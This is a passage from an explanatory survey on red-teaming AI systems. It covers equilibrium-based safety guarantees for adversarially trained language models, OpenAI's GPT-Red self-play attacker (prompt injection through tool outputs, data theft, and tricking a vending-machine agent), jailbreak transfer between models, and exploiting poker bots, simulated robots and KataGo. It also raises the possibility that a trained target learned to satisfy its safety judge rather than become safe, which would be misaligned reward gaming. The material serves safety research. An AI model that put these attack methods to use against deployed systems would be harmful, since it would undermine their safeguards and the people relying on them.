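3. A target that refused every prompt would earn at least 0 against the same attacker.
4. The target could gain by switching to blanket refusal, which is impossible at equilibrium. So there is no such prompt.

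The attacker never has to send y for this argument to work. It only has to be able to.

The proof assumes the target gives one fixed answer to each prompt. Wen and colleagues point out that for a model that samples its answers, the theorem guarantees safety only on average. An invented example with two possible prompts shows how much harm that allows. The best answer to the first prompt is a refusal, worth 0, and the best answer to the second is a safe, helpful reply, worth 0.5. The attacker always sends the first prompt, and the target always refuses it. If the second prompt were sent, the target would give a harmful answer a third of the time and the helpful reply otherwise, for an average of 0.

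The attacker can't gain by switching to the second prompt, since the target averages 0 on both, and the target can't gain by improving its answer to a prompt the attacker never sends. The two strategies are therefore a Nash equilibrium, and the target's exploitability is zero. But a user who sent the second prompt would get a harmful answer one time in three.

This can happen only because good answers offset bad ones in the average. If every safe answer earned 0, any chance of a harmful answer would pull the average below 0, and the theorem would rule it out.

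### Why MAGIC asks for a best reply to every prompt

Wen and colleagues close this gap with a stricter kind of equilibrium. They model red-teaming as a game in which the target sees the attacker's prompt before answering. In a *subgame perfect* equilibrium, the target gives a best reply to every possible prompt, including the ones the attacker never sends.

The proof considers one prompt at a time. If the target sometimes gave an answer with less than the highest possible reward, it could raise its average reward on that prompt by giving the best answer instead. A target that best responds to the prompt therefore gives only answers with the highest possible reward. Since the target can always refuse, and a refusal never earns less than 0, these answers are all safe. In the example above, the target would have to give the helpful reply to the second prompt every time.

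This replaces safety on average with safety in every sampled answer. The difference is large for an erratic target, because it can fail often and still have a good average.

### What the theorems need

Both theorems apply only at an exact equilibrium, and neither shows that training reaches one. Liu and colleagues state that their result describes equilibrium and does not guarantee convergence to it. Wen and colleagues call an exact subgame perfect equilibrium generally intractable for large language models, and they approximate it with alternating training.

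The definition of exploitability gives a weaker guarantee for targets near equilibrium. In the game that Liu and colleagues use, a target with an exploitability of ε has an average payoff of at least −ε on every prompt. But for a language model, a learned attacker gives only a lower bound on ε, so the theorems set no usable limit on how often a deployed model that has not converged will fail.

The attacker must also be able to send any prompt, because the first proof relies on an attacker that sends only the bad one. In practice, Liu and colleagues' attacker rewrites requests that the researchers supply, and it loses reward if it makes a harmful request harmless or a harmless one harmful. Liu and colleagues treat such rules as limits on the attacker's strategies, so the guarantee covers only attackers that obey them. MAGIC's theorem requires a best reply to every prompt, but the target is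 trained only on the prompts that its attacker writes.

Finally, "safe" in both theorems means rated safe by the judge, and different judges can give very different ratings. Wen and colleagues tested their seven-billion-parameter target on 320 plainly harmful requests from a standard test set. Before training, the target failed on about 25 percent of the requests according to both Qwen3Guard, the judge used in training, and GPT-4o. After training, it failed on 1.9 percent according to Qwen3Guard and 13.4 percent according to GPT-4o. They attribute such gaps to GPT-4o's finer scoring, but the target may also have learned to satisfy Qwen3Guard in particular.

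Outside attacks confirm that these targets are far from the safe equilibrium. By the end of training, Liu and colleagues' target gave harmless answers to nearly all of its partner's attacks. But when they tested three trained models with two other methods that also attack in a single message, the attacks succeeded about 10 to 45 percent of the time, depending on the method and the model. A third method, X-Teaming, which spreads its attack over several messages, succeeded 62 to 80 percent of the time, compared with 76 to 88 percent before training. The theorem covers only single exchanges, so the single-message results rule out equilibrium, but the X-Teaming result does not.

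### Training against many targets

GPT-Red's training uses self-play but has no equilibrium theorem. In each round, Wallace and colleagues draw a task and one of several target models. They choose a place for the attack, usually in the output of a tool the target is using, and give the attacker a goal, such as making the target leak private data. The attacker then revises its drafts against that target. The full run used about as much computing power as the reinforcement learning stage of OpenAI's recent GPT-5 models.

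In a smaller controlled experiment, the attacker's success rate rose and fell during training as the attacker found a strategy, the target learned to resist it, and the attacker moved on to another. Simple attacks came first, and some of the strongest kinds appeared only late in training. Targets trained this way also became more robust on separate tests than targets trained against fixed attackers.

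In preliminary self-play runs with a single target, the attacker often settled on a narrow class of strategies. Wallace and colleagues found that adding many targets, especially ones that resist different kinds of attack, gave the attacker an incentive to probe each target for its own weaknesses instead of relying on one attack that worked on all of them.

Wallace and colleagues also trained attackers against a target that did not learn. These attackers improved mainly against the target they had trained on and did worse against held-out ones. They were also more likely to rely on a few strategies. The paper gives no figures for this comparison, so the size of the effect is unknown.

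Liu and colleagues give figures for a similar comparison, in which GPT-4o sorted attacks into 35 tactics. The attacker trained on a frozen target used the same tactic in 86.3 percent of its attacks, even though it started from varied requests. The self-play attacker used no single tactic in more than 30 percent of its attacks.

Joint training does not always keep attacks varied, however. GPT-Red's narrow early attackers came from self-play, and *Learning to Attack and Defend* (2026) reports that its own joint training tends to sharply reduce the variety of attacks, which may leave the target weak against unfamiliar ones. *CHASE* (2026) found that attack quality fell as its attacker trained in three rounds, each against a tougher version of the target. The raw success rate rose from 51 to 76 percent, but the average rating of how convincing the successful attacks were fell from 4.79 to 2.38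 out of 5. Training against a hardened target can apparently lead an attacker to trade quality for success.

### Do the attacks work on other models?

A tester can reuse a trained attacker on a new model by replaying its recorded attacks or by letting it search for new ones. The recorded attacks may fail on a model where a new search would succeed.

The clearest evidence that recorded attacks can be specific to one model comes from an early GPT-Red run. Wallace and colleagues trained an attacker against nine frozen models, then replayed the attacks it found for each model on the other eight. The attacker had learned to study each model and adapt to it, and its successful attacks did not always transfer. A tester who only replayed attacks recorded on one of the nine would have missed some failures in the others.

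Other results from the same project count against the worry. Wallace and colleagues saved versions of the attacker and the target at several points during self-play and tested them against each other. Later attackers did better against almost every version of the target, including the earliest. If practice on strong targets had made the attacker worse at beating weak ones, later attackers should have done worse against the early targets.

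The researchers also took attacks from GPT-Red's training and replayed them on GPT models that had not been part of it. The attacks worked much more often on earlier GPT-5 models, up to nearly twice as often. Here, attacks developed against strong targets were even more effective against weaker ones, without being tailored to them.

GPT-Red attempted ten data-theft tasks that it had not trained on. It made about as much progress on the easy ones as GPT-5.5, the model it started from, and kept finding attacks on the harder ones, where GPT-5.5 stalled. GPT-Red also attacked an AI agent that ran a vending machine in OpenAI's office. After practising on a simulation, it achieved all three of its goals against the real agent, including cutting the price of an expensive item to 50 cents.

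This evidence is limited because the self-play targets were stages of a single training run and the replay test used models from a single developer. An older model in such a series may have most of the newer one's weaknesses plus some of its own, which would make transfer easy. *CHASE* gives some support for this, since its attack families kept the same rank order from round to round.

Second, a high success rate on an older model does not show that the attacks cover all the ways it can fail. Attacks recorded against a newer model could work twice as often on the older one and still miss a whole kind of failure that only the older one has. To measure what they missed, researchers would have to train an attacker directly on the older model and compare the failures it finds with those the recorded attacks found.

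### A hardened target and four ordinary ones

Wen and colleagues tested an attacker on models from several developers. They trained it alongside an increasingly robust version of Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model. The attacker then rewrote each of 600 harmful requests once, and GPT-4o judged the answers. They compared the attacker with ordinary Qwen2.5-7B rewriting the same requests.

| Target | Success of untrained attacker | Success of trained attacker |
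|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 37.3% | 58.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 25.0% | 35.8% |
| Mistral 7B | 46.8% | 64.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 24.7% | 31.3% |
| The hardened target it trained with | 10.5% | 9.0% |

The trained attacker did better than the untrained one on all four ordinary models. On its own training partner it did slightly worse, but the difference is only nine requests out of 600 and could easily be chance. A tester who tried the trained attacker only on its training partner would have concluded that the training had achieved nothing.

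Some of the improvement may have come from an earlier stage, in which the attacker learned from worked examples of 20 ways to rewrite a request before it faced any target. The test does show that skill gained against a hardened target is useful against other targets. But it did not include attackers trained directly against Llama, Mistral or Gemini, so it can't show how many more failures they would have found.

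The training partner's result also affects how to interpret production models' scores, because OpenAI uses GPT-Red directly to train those models. GPT-Red succeeded against GPT-5.6 less than 4 percent of the time on scenarios from a 2025 prompt-injection contest. A low success rate is weaker evidence of safety when the attacker helped train the target than when the attacker is unfamiliar. Wallace and colleagues therefore also replayed the contest's human-written attacks, and GPT-5.6 resisted all of them. But people had written those attacks for earlier models and could not adapt them to GPT-5.6.

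### Similar models share weaknesses

*Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability* (Angell, Brinkmann and He, 2025) is the largest of these transfer studies and concerns the resemblance between models. The researchers applied 33 known attack methods to 313 harmful requests, producing 10,329 prompts. They collected ten answers to each prompt from each of 20 open models with 500 million to 70 billion parameters. A judge scored each answer from 0 to 1 for how helpful it was to someone with the harmful goal. An attack's *strength* on one model was its average score over the ten answers. The attack succeeded on another model if the worst of that model's ten answers scored at least 0.5.

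The researchers measured how similar two models are using only harmless prompts. A language model internally represents each prompt as a long list of numbers, and prompts that the model treats alike get similar lists. For each of 10,000 prompts, the researchers found the 100 other prompts with the most similar lists in each model. Two models count as similar if these sets of neighbours overlap a lot.

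An attack's strength on one model predicted its success on another, and the prediction was better when the two models were more similar. Attack strength was never a poor predictor between highly similar models, but some dissimilar pairs also showed strong transfer. Similarity and transfer were more strongly linked among models with at least 14 billion parameters.

Angell and colleagues then made a stand-in more like its target. They trained it on the target's answers to 52,000 harmless instructions, and never sent the target a harmful one. They also trained it on its own refusals so that it would keep its safety training. In one of three experiments, similarity rose from 0.28 to 0.42. In all three, attacks developed on the retrained stand-in worked better on the target than attacks developed on the original. This gives testers a reason to choose a stand-in that resembles the target, whether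 or not the stand-in is hard to attack.

The definition of success makes transfer look more dependable than it is in a single attempt, because an attack that works 10 percent of the time has a 65 percent chance of succeeding at least once in ten runs. The prompts in the main comparison also came from general methods, so an attack that a learner has fitted to one model, as in GPT-Red's nine-model test, may be less likely to carry over.

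Attacks sometimes transfer between models of very different sizes. *Exploring and Developing a Pre-Model Safeguard with Draft Models* (2026) shows a prompt that an automated method optimised for a Llama model with 70 billion parameters and that also drew an unsafe answer from a model with 125 million. The paper also cites earlier work in which attacks developed on open models succeeded on closed ones. These cases show that a weak model can share a strong model's failures, but they provide little evidence about the failures that only the weak model has.

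### What human testers may still find

Against GPT-5.1, GPT-Red also found successful attacks in far more of the contest scenarios than the human red-teamers had. Wallace and colleagues caution that this does not mean it is better than humans in general, because people may think of scenarios or classes of attack that GPT-Red misses. The comparison could not fully test for this, since it gave GPT-Red existing scenarios.

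OpenAI still uses expert humans and external testers to look for gaps with a diverse set of approaches, according to its safety information for the GPT-5.6 preview. It also used more than 700,000 GPU-hours on an automated search for universal jailbreaks, which are attacks that work across many harmful requests. Because that search favours broad attacks, it could easily miss a failure that depends on one unusual situation.

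## How exploitable were poker programs that looked nearly equal?

Nobody can calculate how much the best possible attacker could gain against a language model. Researchers can calculate the equivalent exactly for small poker games, and for larger ones they have spent a decade building attackers that each play against one known program. In a 2016 competition, the three best programs for no-limit hold'em had almost equal results. An attacker with access to their strategies then won over a hundred times more per hand from two of them than any of the three had won from another.

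### Why the worst case is hard to calculate

A tournament ranks programs only against one another, so the ranking can depend on who enters. Exploitability doesn't depend on the entrants, but calculating it requires finding the exact best response to a program. A computer can do this by working backwards from every possible end of the game. At each decision the attacker might face, it averages each action's payoff over the hands the target could hold, weighting each hand by how likely the target is to have reached that point with it. It keeps the action with the highest average, then moves one step back.

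The calculation has to cover the whole game, because the value of an early bet depends on everything that could follow it, and the weight given to each possibility depends on everything the target did earlier. If the computer skipped a branch, it might miss the mistake that loses the target the most.

Timbers and colleagues report that measuring a program's exploitability exactly takes 30 millionths of a second in Leduc hold'em. Lisý and Bowling (2016), in *Eqilibrium Approximation Quality of Current No-Limit Poker Bots*, credit exact measurement with much of the progress in limit hold'em. The program Cepheus essentially solved that game in 2015 after more than 900 processor-years of computing. No-limit hold'em is far too large for exact measurement.

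A tester can still get a lower bound from any attacker α that obeys the rules, because no attacker earns more on average than a best response does:

u(α, σ) ≤ u(BR(σ), σ)

Poker players swap seats between hands, so the value of the game is zero and the attacker's average winnings are, apart from sampling error, a lower bound on the target's exploitability. A small win therefore doesn't prove that the target is hard to exploit, and we learn nothing from a loss, because exploitability is never below zero.

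### An attacker that looks one action ahead

In two-player no-limit hold'em, one player must bet a fixed amount, the big blind, and the other must bet half as much. Each player holds two private cards. Five public cards appear in three stages, with a round of betting before the first stage and another after each stage. Players can fold, match the other's bet or raise by any amount up to their whole stack, which was 200 big blinds in the competition.

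Lisý and Bowling's attacker, *Local Best Response*, has access to the target's strategy, so it can look up how likely the target is to take each action with each hand.

1. At the start of a hand, it treats every pair of cards it can't see as equally likely to be the target's.
2. After each action by the target, it multiplies the probability of every hand by the chance that the target would have acted that way with it. It then rescales the results to add up to 1.
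3. On its own turn, it calculates its chance of winning if nobody bets again and both players simply call to the end.
4. For each bet it is considering, it calculates how often the target would fold at once, and its own chance of winning against the hands that would not fold.
5. It takes the action with the highest average payoff, or folds if every other action would lose money.

Suppose the pot holds 10 chips and the attacker has no bet to match. If it would win 40 percent of the time with no more betting, passing is worth 4 chips. If it bets 10 chips, the target would fold 60 percent of the time, and the attacker would win 25 percent of the time when the target calls. The bet is worth 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × (0.25 × 20 − 0.75 × 10) = 5 chips, so the attacker bets.

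This attacker does not plan for later rounds and ignores the possibility that the target will raise. These shortcuts mean it needs little enough computation to run against competition programs. They can also make it play badly, but whatever it wins is still a valid lower bound on the target's exploitability.

### Three targets that ignore their cards

Lisý and Bowling first tried the attacker on three very simple targets. One always calls, and its exploitability is easy to work out. The best response is to call until all the public cards are out, then bet the whole stack of 200 big blinds on the better half of hands. Those hands win three quarters of the time, so the attacker gains 200 × 1/2 × (3/4 − 1/4) = 50 big blinds per hand. A player who folds every hand loses only 0.75 big blinds per hand.

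The table gives the attacker's winnings in big blinds per hand. When the attacker could bet, it chose between betting the size of the pot and betting its whole stack.

| What the attacker could do | Target always calls | Target calls half the time, otherwise raises at random | Target acts at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fold or call in all four rounds | 0 | 7.1 | 15.7 |
| Only call for two rounds, then fold or call | 0 | 16.2 | 2.2 |
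| Bet in all four rounds | 34.0 | 23.1 | 39.1 |
| Only call for two rounds, then bet | 49.0 | 24.4 | 80.7 |

An attacker that can only fold or call has no reason to fold against a target that never bets, so both players call to the end and break even. This gives a lower bound of 0 on the target's exploitability, which is consistent with perfect play. However, an attacker that can also bet could win 50 big blinds per hand from the same target.

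Letting the attacker bet in every round raised its winnings to 34. It missed the other 16 because it bet everything as soon as its chance of winning passed 50 percent, often before the public cards had shown whether its hand was any good. Making it wait two rounds recovered nearly all of the difference. The attacker fell short even though its main assumption, that the target calls to the end, is exactly true of this target.

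The attacker's restrictions also change which target looks worst. When the attacker can only fold or call, the target that always calls appears the safest of the three. When the attacker can also bet in the last two rounds, that target loses twice as much as the one that often raises. Lisý and Bowling suggest that frequent raises protect a target somewhat, because they force the attacker to fold or commit chips before it has seen many cards.

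An attacker that waited and never bet won more than twice as much from the target that often raises, but 86 percent less from the random target. The random target's great weakness is that it folds half the time when the attacker bets everything, even with hands that would clearly win, and an attacker that can't bet never triggers this mistake.

### The 2016 competition programs

The leading no-limit programs of the time used strategies computed for a simplified game. Their designers grouped similar hands, allowed only a few bet sizes and computed an approximate equilibrium for the resulting game. During play, the program matched each real situation to the nearest one in the simplified game. In the 2016 Annual Computer Poker Competition, Baby Tartanian8, from Carnegie Mellon University, finished first, ahead of Slumbot and Act1. In each match among the three, the winning margin was less than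 0.024 big blinds per hand.

Lisý and Bowling tested Slumbot, Act1 and two older University of Alberta programs, both named Hyperborean. They did not test the winner. The last column of the table shows an extra program that did not group hands. Winnings are again in big blinds per hand.

| What the attacker could do | Hyperborean 2013 | Hyperborean 2014 | Slumbot | Act1 | Program without hand groups |
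|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fold or call in all four rounds | 1.05 | 0.72 | 0.52 | 0.41 | −0.42 |
| Use 56 bet sizes in all four rounds | 0.62 | 0.57 | 0.76 | 2.43 | 1.61 |
| Only call for two rounds, then use two bet sizes | 4.04 | 3.85 | 4.02 | 2.60 | −0.54 |
| Only call for two rounds, then use 56 bet sizes | 5.06 | 4.68 | 3.76 | 3.30 | 2.40 |

At its best setting, the attacker won more than 3 big blinds per hand from each of the four competition programs. Each program would have lost less than a quarter as much by folding every hand. Act1 was the least exploitable by this measure, although it had lost to Slumbot in the competition.

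The competition did not reveal these weaknesses because the entrants were aiming for equilibrium, and an equilibrium player doesn't look for an opponent's mistakes. The entrants also could not read each other's strategies, whereas Lisý and Bowling's attacker could read its target's. Some of the gap between 0.024 and 3 therefore comes from better information rather than a better choice of what to train against.

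The attacker played far from perfectly. It won less from both Hyperborean programs when it could choose among 56 bet sizes in every round than when it could only fold or call. A true best response never does worse with more options, because it can ignore the extra ones. Timbers and colleagues count this sensitivity to the available actions among the method's main problems.

The program without hand groups had trained in a game with only two bet sizes and stacks of 100 big blinds. In that game, an exact best response wins 0.09 big blinds per hand from it, and Local Best Response lost 0.54. But the attacker won 2.40 when it used bet sizes the program hadn't trained on, and 1.85 with only a few of them. The program was close to a rational target in the game it had trained on, but far from one in the full game.

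Unfamiliar bet sizes mattered much less for the other programs. Against Hyperborean 2014, the attacker did no better with 56 bet sizes than with the sizes already built into the program, so most of the weakness it found came from how the program grouped hands.

### Learning the attack

Local Best Response works only in poker, because its rule for evaluating a position is specific to the game. In 2020, Timbers and colleagues replaced the rule with a learned one. Their attacker also calculates the exact probabilities of the target's hidden hands. At each decision, it deals the target a hand according to these probabilities and tries out a line of play. It repeats this hundreds of times, returning more often to actions that have done well. When a trial stops before the end of the game, a neural network estimates the position's value. The network learns from the results of these searches and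 of the games that follow, so its estimates improve as the attacker plays.

In games small enough to calculate exploitability exactly, the method came close to the true value. Against random play, the version with a neural network found 86 percent of the true exploitability in Leduc hold'em and 94 percent in Liar's Dice, a bluffing game. Against agents trained by ordinary reinforcement learning, it found 93 and 97 percent. Exact calculation is still much better where it is possible, because the learned attacker took five million times as long in Leduc hold'em.

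In simplified no-limit hold'em, Timbers and colleagues compared the learned attacker with Local Best Response on the same three bad players. The learned attacker did poorly only against the player that always calls.

| Target | Share of exploitability that Local Best Response found | Share that the learned attacker found |
|---|---|---|
| Always folds | 99.7% | 100% |
| Always calls | 99% | 69% |
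| Acts at random | 65% | 99% |

Each attacker missed about a third of a weakness that the other attacker found almost completely. Local Best Response does well against the target that always calls because it already assumes that its opponent will always call. Beating the random target requires planning several actions ahead, which Local Best Response can't do.

An equilibrium strategy finds mistakes less reliably than either of the other two methods. When Timbers and colleagues played a near-equilibrium strategy against the self-taught agents, it won 87 percent of the available reward in Liar's Dice but only 30 percent in Leduc hold'em.

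Chess and Go have no exact exploitability figure to compare with the learned attacker's results. In chess, the attacker beat an early version of a program built like AlphaZero, DeepMind's game-playing system, but could not beat versions with at least twice as much training. Timbers and colleagues suspect that it never won a game by chance and so had no reward to learn from. The later versions may have been sound, or they may have had weaknesses that this attacker could not find. In Go, the attacker beat a strong program by exploiting the way the game is scored.

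### What later programs and measurements changed

Milec, Kubíček and Lisý (2021), in *Continual Depth-limited Responses for Computing Counter-strategies in Sequential Games*, built an attacker that searches a few actions ahead using the target's real strategy, then values the resulting positions as if both players were perfect. It won 1.77 big blinds per hand from a newer version of Slumbot, compared with 1.39 for Local Best Response and 1.26 for the learned attacker. Apart from sampling error, Slumbot's true exploitability is at least as high as the highest of these results, so a tester who ran only one of the other two attackers would have understated it by more than a fifth.

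Making Local Best Response wait for two rounds had exposed most of the weakness in the 2016 Slumbot, but it no longer helped against this one. Searching further ahead did not always help either. An attacker that finds an early mistake may steer the game toward it and miss a branch where the target would have made a much bigger one.

The same researchers calculated how much the most profitable equilibrium strategy wins from a random target. In Leduc hold'em, it won 33 percent of what a best response would win. In three increasingly large versions of the card game Goofspiel, it won 77, 50 and 46 percent. Their own attacker won at least 96 percent in all four games when it searched three actions ahead, even though it assumed perfect play after that. An attacker that assumes a largely rational target can apparently still find most of the target's mistakes if it also takes the target's actual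 behavior into account.

Local Best Response has had little success against more recent programs. Kubíček, Lisý and Sandholm (2026), in *Regularized policy gradient with learned mixtures of Gaussians*, used self-play to train a hold'em program that roughly tied with Slumbot over 900,000 hands. Local Best Response lost 1.62 big blinds per hand to it. The program may well be much harder to exploit than those of 2016, but a negative lower bound on its exploitability isn't evidence of that. Local Best Response also lost to Lisý and Bowling's program without hand groups until it tried other bet sizes.

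A falling estimate of exploitability is ambiguous too. *Beyond Reasoning* (2025) trained attackers on successive versions of a program for Liar's Poker, another bluffing game. The attackers earned about 1 unit per round from an early version and about 0.25 from later ones. Winning every round with a successful bid would earn 2 per round. The program probably improved, but the attackers' earnings would also have fallen if its remaining mistakes had only become harder to find.

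Testers need a new attacker for each version because, as Martin and Sandholm (2023) point out in *ApproxED*, a small change in one player's strategy can require a completely different reply. In rock-paper-scissors, if the target plays rock 34 percent of the time and the other moves 33 percent each, the best response is to play paper every time. If the target shifts one percentage point from rock to paper, the best response becomes scissors every time. To avoid starting the attacker's training again after every change, Martin and Sandholm train a network that takes the target's strategy as input and produces a reply.

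Exploitability can now be measured exactly in larger games. Rudolph, Lichtlé and colleagues (2025), in *Reevaluating Policy Gradient Methods for Imperfect-Information Games*, released software that calculates it in roughly 30 to 90 seconds for five games, including forms of tic-tac-toe and Hex in which players can't see each other's moves. Each game has between 6 and 27 million situations that a player can tell apart. They consider tiny games such as Leduc hold'em a poor guide to large ones, because tiny games require near-exact play in a few recurring situations, while large games require sound play in situations the program has never met.

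When a target's exact exploitability is known, researchers can also use it to measure how well an attacker performs. *AlphaExploitem* (2026) reports an attacker's winnings as a fraction of what an exact best response would win, which makes results comparable across targets that differ greatly in exploitability. No serious no-limit hold'em program has a known exact exploitability yet. In *Test-time Reinforcement Learning in Imperfect Information Games*, Kubíček, Lisý and Sandholm (2026) still compare programs for large games head to head, and they acknowledge that this is an imperfect proxy for exploitability.

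The simple targets show how imperfect it can be. *GTO Wizard Benchmark* (Provost, Ilenic and colleagues, 2026) describes a public test in which poker programs play GTO Wizard AI, a commercial program that stays close to equilibrium and had beaten Slumbot by 0.19 big blinds per hand. The researchers also ran GTO Wizard AI against simple targets, with the same stacks as in the 2016 competition. The table compares its winnings, in big blinds per hand, with those of attackers fitted to each target.

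| Target | GTO Wizard AI won | A fitted attacker wins |
|---|---|---|
| Always folds | 0.65 | 0.75 |
| Always calls | 2.41 | 50 |
| Acts at random | 2.85 | at least 80.7 |

The last row is only a rough comparison because the two random targets may have chosen their bet sizes differently. The figures for the target that always calls are directly comparable, and GTO Wizard AI, the near-equilibrium program, won about 5 percent of what could be won from it. An opponent that knew this target never folds would stop bluffing and bet its whole stack on good hands, but GTO Wizard AI does not adjust to its opponents.

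Provost and colleagues acknowledge that their benchmark detects only actions a perfect player would never take. It misses what they call frequency mistakes, in which a player takes sound actions too often or too rarely. They propose adding an opponent that models each player so that the benchmark can also measure exploitability.

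## What did attackers trained on the actual opponent find in Go and simulated robotics?

The poker attackers could look up how likely their target was to take each action with each hand. In simulated robotics and in Go, researchers instead trained attackers by letting them play a frozen copy of the target many thousands of times. These attackers did not become good players themselves, but they beat targets that had become strong through self-play.

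### Robots that fell over untouched

In *Adversarial Policies*, Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2019) attacked simulated robots that other researchers had trained by self-play. In the game You Shall Not Pass, a humanoid runner tries to cross a finish line while a humanoid blocker tries to stop it. The other games were a penalty shootout and sumo wrestling.

The targets had trained for 680 million to 1.36 billion time steps against old versions of their opponents. Gleave and colleagues froze the targets and trained each attacker for 20 million steps, less than 3 percent as long. The attacker could not inspect the target's network. It received a positive reward for winning and a negative one for losing or tying.

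The trained blocker never stood up but lay contorted on the ground, and the runner usually fell over without being touched. The trained blocker won 86 percent of its games, compared with 47 percent for the self-play blocker, which tried to get in the runner's way.

To test whether any strange opponent would have confused the runner, the researchers tried one that moved at random and another that exerted no force. Both won less than 1 percent of the time in You Shall Not Pass and in sumo, so strange play alone did not expose these failures. Their win rates reached 30 to 50 percent in penalty shootouts, where a goalkeeper that does nothing wins whenever the kicker misses.

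A further test hid the blocker from the runner, by always reporting the blocker's position as a typical starting position.

| Blocker | Wins against the normal runner | Wins against a runner that cannot see it |
|---|---|---|
| From self-play | 47% | 78% |
| Trained attacker | 86% | 1% |

When the runner couldn't see its opponent, it did worse against an ordinary blocker but became almost unbeatable against the trained attacker. The attacker could win only by using body positions it had found that made the runner's network respond badly.

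The attackers were less successful in sumo, where a player that falls over loses. They learned to kneel in the middle of the ring. One target fell over in 88 percent of games while trying to tackle the kneeling attacker, but against two others the attackers won only 62 and 45 percent of games, less than the best self-play opponents won. Even an attacker trained on the actual target can do worse than an ordinary opponent.

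Retraining the runner against the attacker cut the attacker's win rate to about 10 percent. Gleave and colleagues then trained new attackers on the retrained runners. The new attackers won at least as often as the first attacker had, by lying on the ground and tripping the runner. They also beat the original runner, even though they had trained on the retrained ones.

### Searching with the target's own network

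The simulated robots were clumsier than people, so their failures might have reflected a lack of skill. Wang, Gleave and colleagues therefore attacked KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program (*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, 2023). In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a grid to surround territory. They capture a group of enemy stones by filling every empty point next to it.

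KataGo's neural network takes a position and outputs a probability for each possible next move and an estimate of who will win. Before it plays, KataGo explores possible continuations with Monte Carlo tree search, the method Timbers and colleagues adapted for their learned attacker. Each step of the search follows a promising line of play to a new position, which the network evaluates. After a set number of steps, KataGo favours the moves the search explored most.

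The search also has to choose moves for the opponent. Ordinary tree search does this with the player's own network, picking whatever seems worst for the player, so it models the opponent as a copy of the player. This works in self-play, where the opponent is a copy. But in an attack, Wang and colleagues write, "it would be a mistake to model the victim's behavior" with the attacker's network. Such a search would predict that the target answers a trap as the attacker would, and could discard a trap that works only on KataGo.

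The attacker therefore searches normally on its own turns and uses KataGo's network to predict moves on KataGo's turns. The simpler version samples a move directly from the network's probabilities, which is how KataGo plays when it does no searching. The fuller version runs KataGo's entire search at each of KataGo's turns, which predicts its moves much better but multiplies the computation by the number of steps in that search. Both versions require the ability to run KataGo's network on any position, but not access to its weights.

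The attacker's network started with random weights, partly so that it would learn to exploit weaknesses instead of just becoming a stronger Go player. Because a random network loses almost every game to KataGo, it has few wins to learn from. Wang and colleagues therefore trained it against early versions of KataGo first and moved it to a later version once it was winning more than half its games. For the main attack, they then gradually increased the amount of search the target used.

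### Two failures in a superhuman player

The first successful attacker won 99.9 percent of its games against KataGo playing without search, a setting in which KataGo is roughly as strong as a weak professional. The attacker claimed one corner of the board and scattered stones elsewhere. KataGo then passed, the attacker passed too, and the game ended with the attacker ahead because the scattered stones had prevented KataGo from scoring most of its territory.

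Human players would usually agree to remove those stones before counting. However, KataGo had trained under the rules that Wang and colleagues used, so a difference in rules doesn't explain its losses. The researchers had also turned off its optional settings for human-style play. After its last move, KataGo's network estimated its chance of winning at above 99.5 percent, but it won only 1.2 percent of these games.

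Wang and colleagues then barred KataGo from passing until passing could no longer change the result. The attacker lost every game against this version, so they trained a new attacker. It let KataGo build a large ring of stones around a small group, then surrounded the ring and captured it. For most of the game, KataGo's network typically estimated KataGo's chance of winning at over 99 percent, and the estimate often changed only one move before the capture.

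| Target | Search steps per move | Attacker's win rate | Games |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo with the passing rule | none | 100% | 1,048 |
| KataGo with the passing rule | 4,096 | 95.7% | 1,052 |
| Ordinary KataGo | 4,096 | 97.3% | 1,000 |
| Ordinary KataGo | 1 million | 82% | 50 |
| Ordinary KataGo | 10 million | 72% | 50 |

KataGo is already much stronger than any human at 4,096 search steps. Ten million steps take more than an hour per move on high-end consumer hardware. The last two win rates come from only 50 games each and could easily be off by ten points, but they leave little doubt that the attack still works against an enormous amount of search. The researchers also took five positions from games that KataGo had lost at a million steps and gave it a billion steps to find the saving move. It chose a losing move in all five.

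Training this attacker took just under 14 percent of the computing power used to train KataGo. An earlier version used 7.6 percent and won 94 percent of its games at 4,096 steps.

The attacker was nevertheless a poor Go player. A novice on the research team beat it, and after more than 2,300 games on a public server it ranked at about beginner level. Amateurs beat the attacker, the attacker beats KataGo, and KataGo beats professionals, who beat amateurs. Game theorists call such a cycle *non-transitive*, and the simplest example is rock-paper-scissors. Some researchers had argued that these cycles become rarer among highly skilled players of real games. If so, self-play should have fewer problems as programs improve, but KataGo was far beyond human level and still lost to an attacker that amateurs could beat.

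An equilibrium player could not lose this often to anyone in an evenly balanced game, so KataGo, though strong, was an off-equilibrium target. It also failed very consistently. A Go expert on the team studied the attacker's games, learned to build the ring without a computer's help, and won 14 of 15 games against a KataGo program on the public server. The expert also won after giving that program nine extra stones at the start, an advantage that would let a human professional beat practically anyone.

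A failure this regular suits an attacker that learns from rewards, because the same plan keeps working, whereas it might not against an erratic target. The robot experiments are slightly closer to the erratic case because the robots chose their actions partly at random, but Gleave and colleagues did not vary how random they were. Neither project shows whether erratic behaviour hides failures from a learning attacker.

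### How good the attacker's model has to be

Wang and colleagues' first attacker, which exploited passing, had trained only against KataGo without search. When KataGo searched for just 8 steps per move, the attacker won 15 percent of games using the model that assumes KataGo doesn't search, and 88 percent using the model that reproduces KataGo's search. The attacker's network and the target were the same in both cases, so the whole difference came from predicting the target's moves more accurately.

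Giving the attacker more search steps with the simpler model did not raise its win rate against the same 8-step KataGo. With the fuller model, the attacker's win rate fell to 8 percent when KataGo searched for 16 steps.

This is good evidence that an attacker needs an accurate model of its target. But the model that used less compute represented KataGo as weaker than it was, whereas assuming rationality would make an attacker treat its target as stronger than it is. The experiment does not measure how much an attacker loses from that second error.

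Partly correcting an attacker's predictions of its opponent can be enough to fix some of its mistakes. Wang and colleagues looked at 50 games that the ring-building attacker had played against KataGo running a million steps of search. The attacker lost nine, five of them after making a mistake from a winning position. The researchers replayed those five decisions with better predictions of KataGo's replies. Simulating 10 steps of KataGo's search fixed two of the mistakes, 100 steps fixed three, and 100,000 steps fixed all five.

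However, the fuller model did not improve the fully trained attacker's results against targets with up to 128 steps. The attacker already won nearly all of those games with the simpler model. Once an attacker has learned a reliable way to exploit a consistent failure, it apparently has less need to predict each reply.

### Strong targets, weaker targets and different programs

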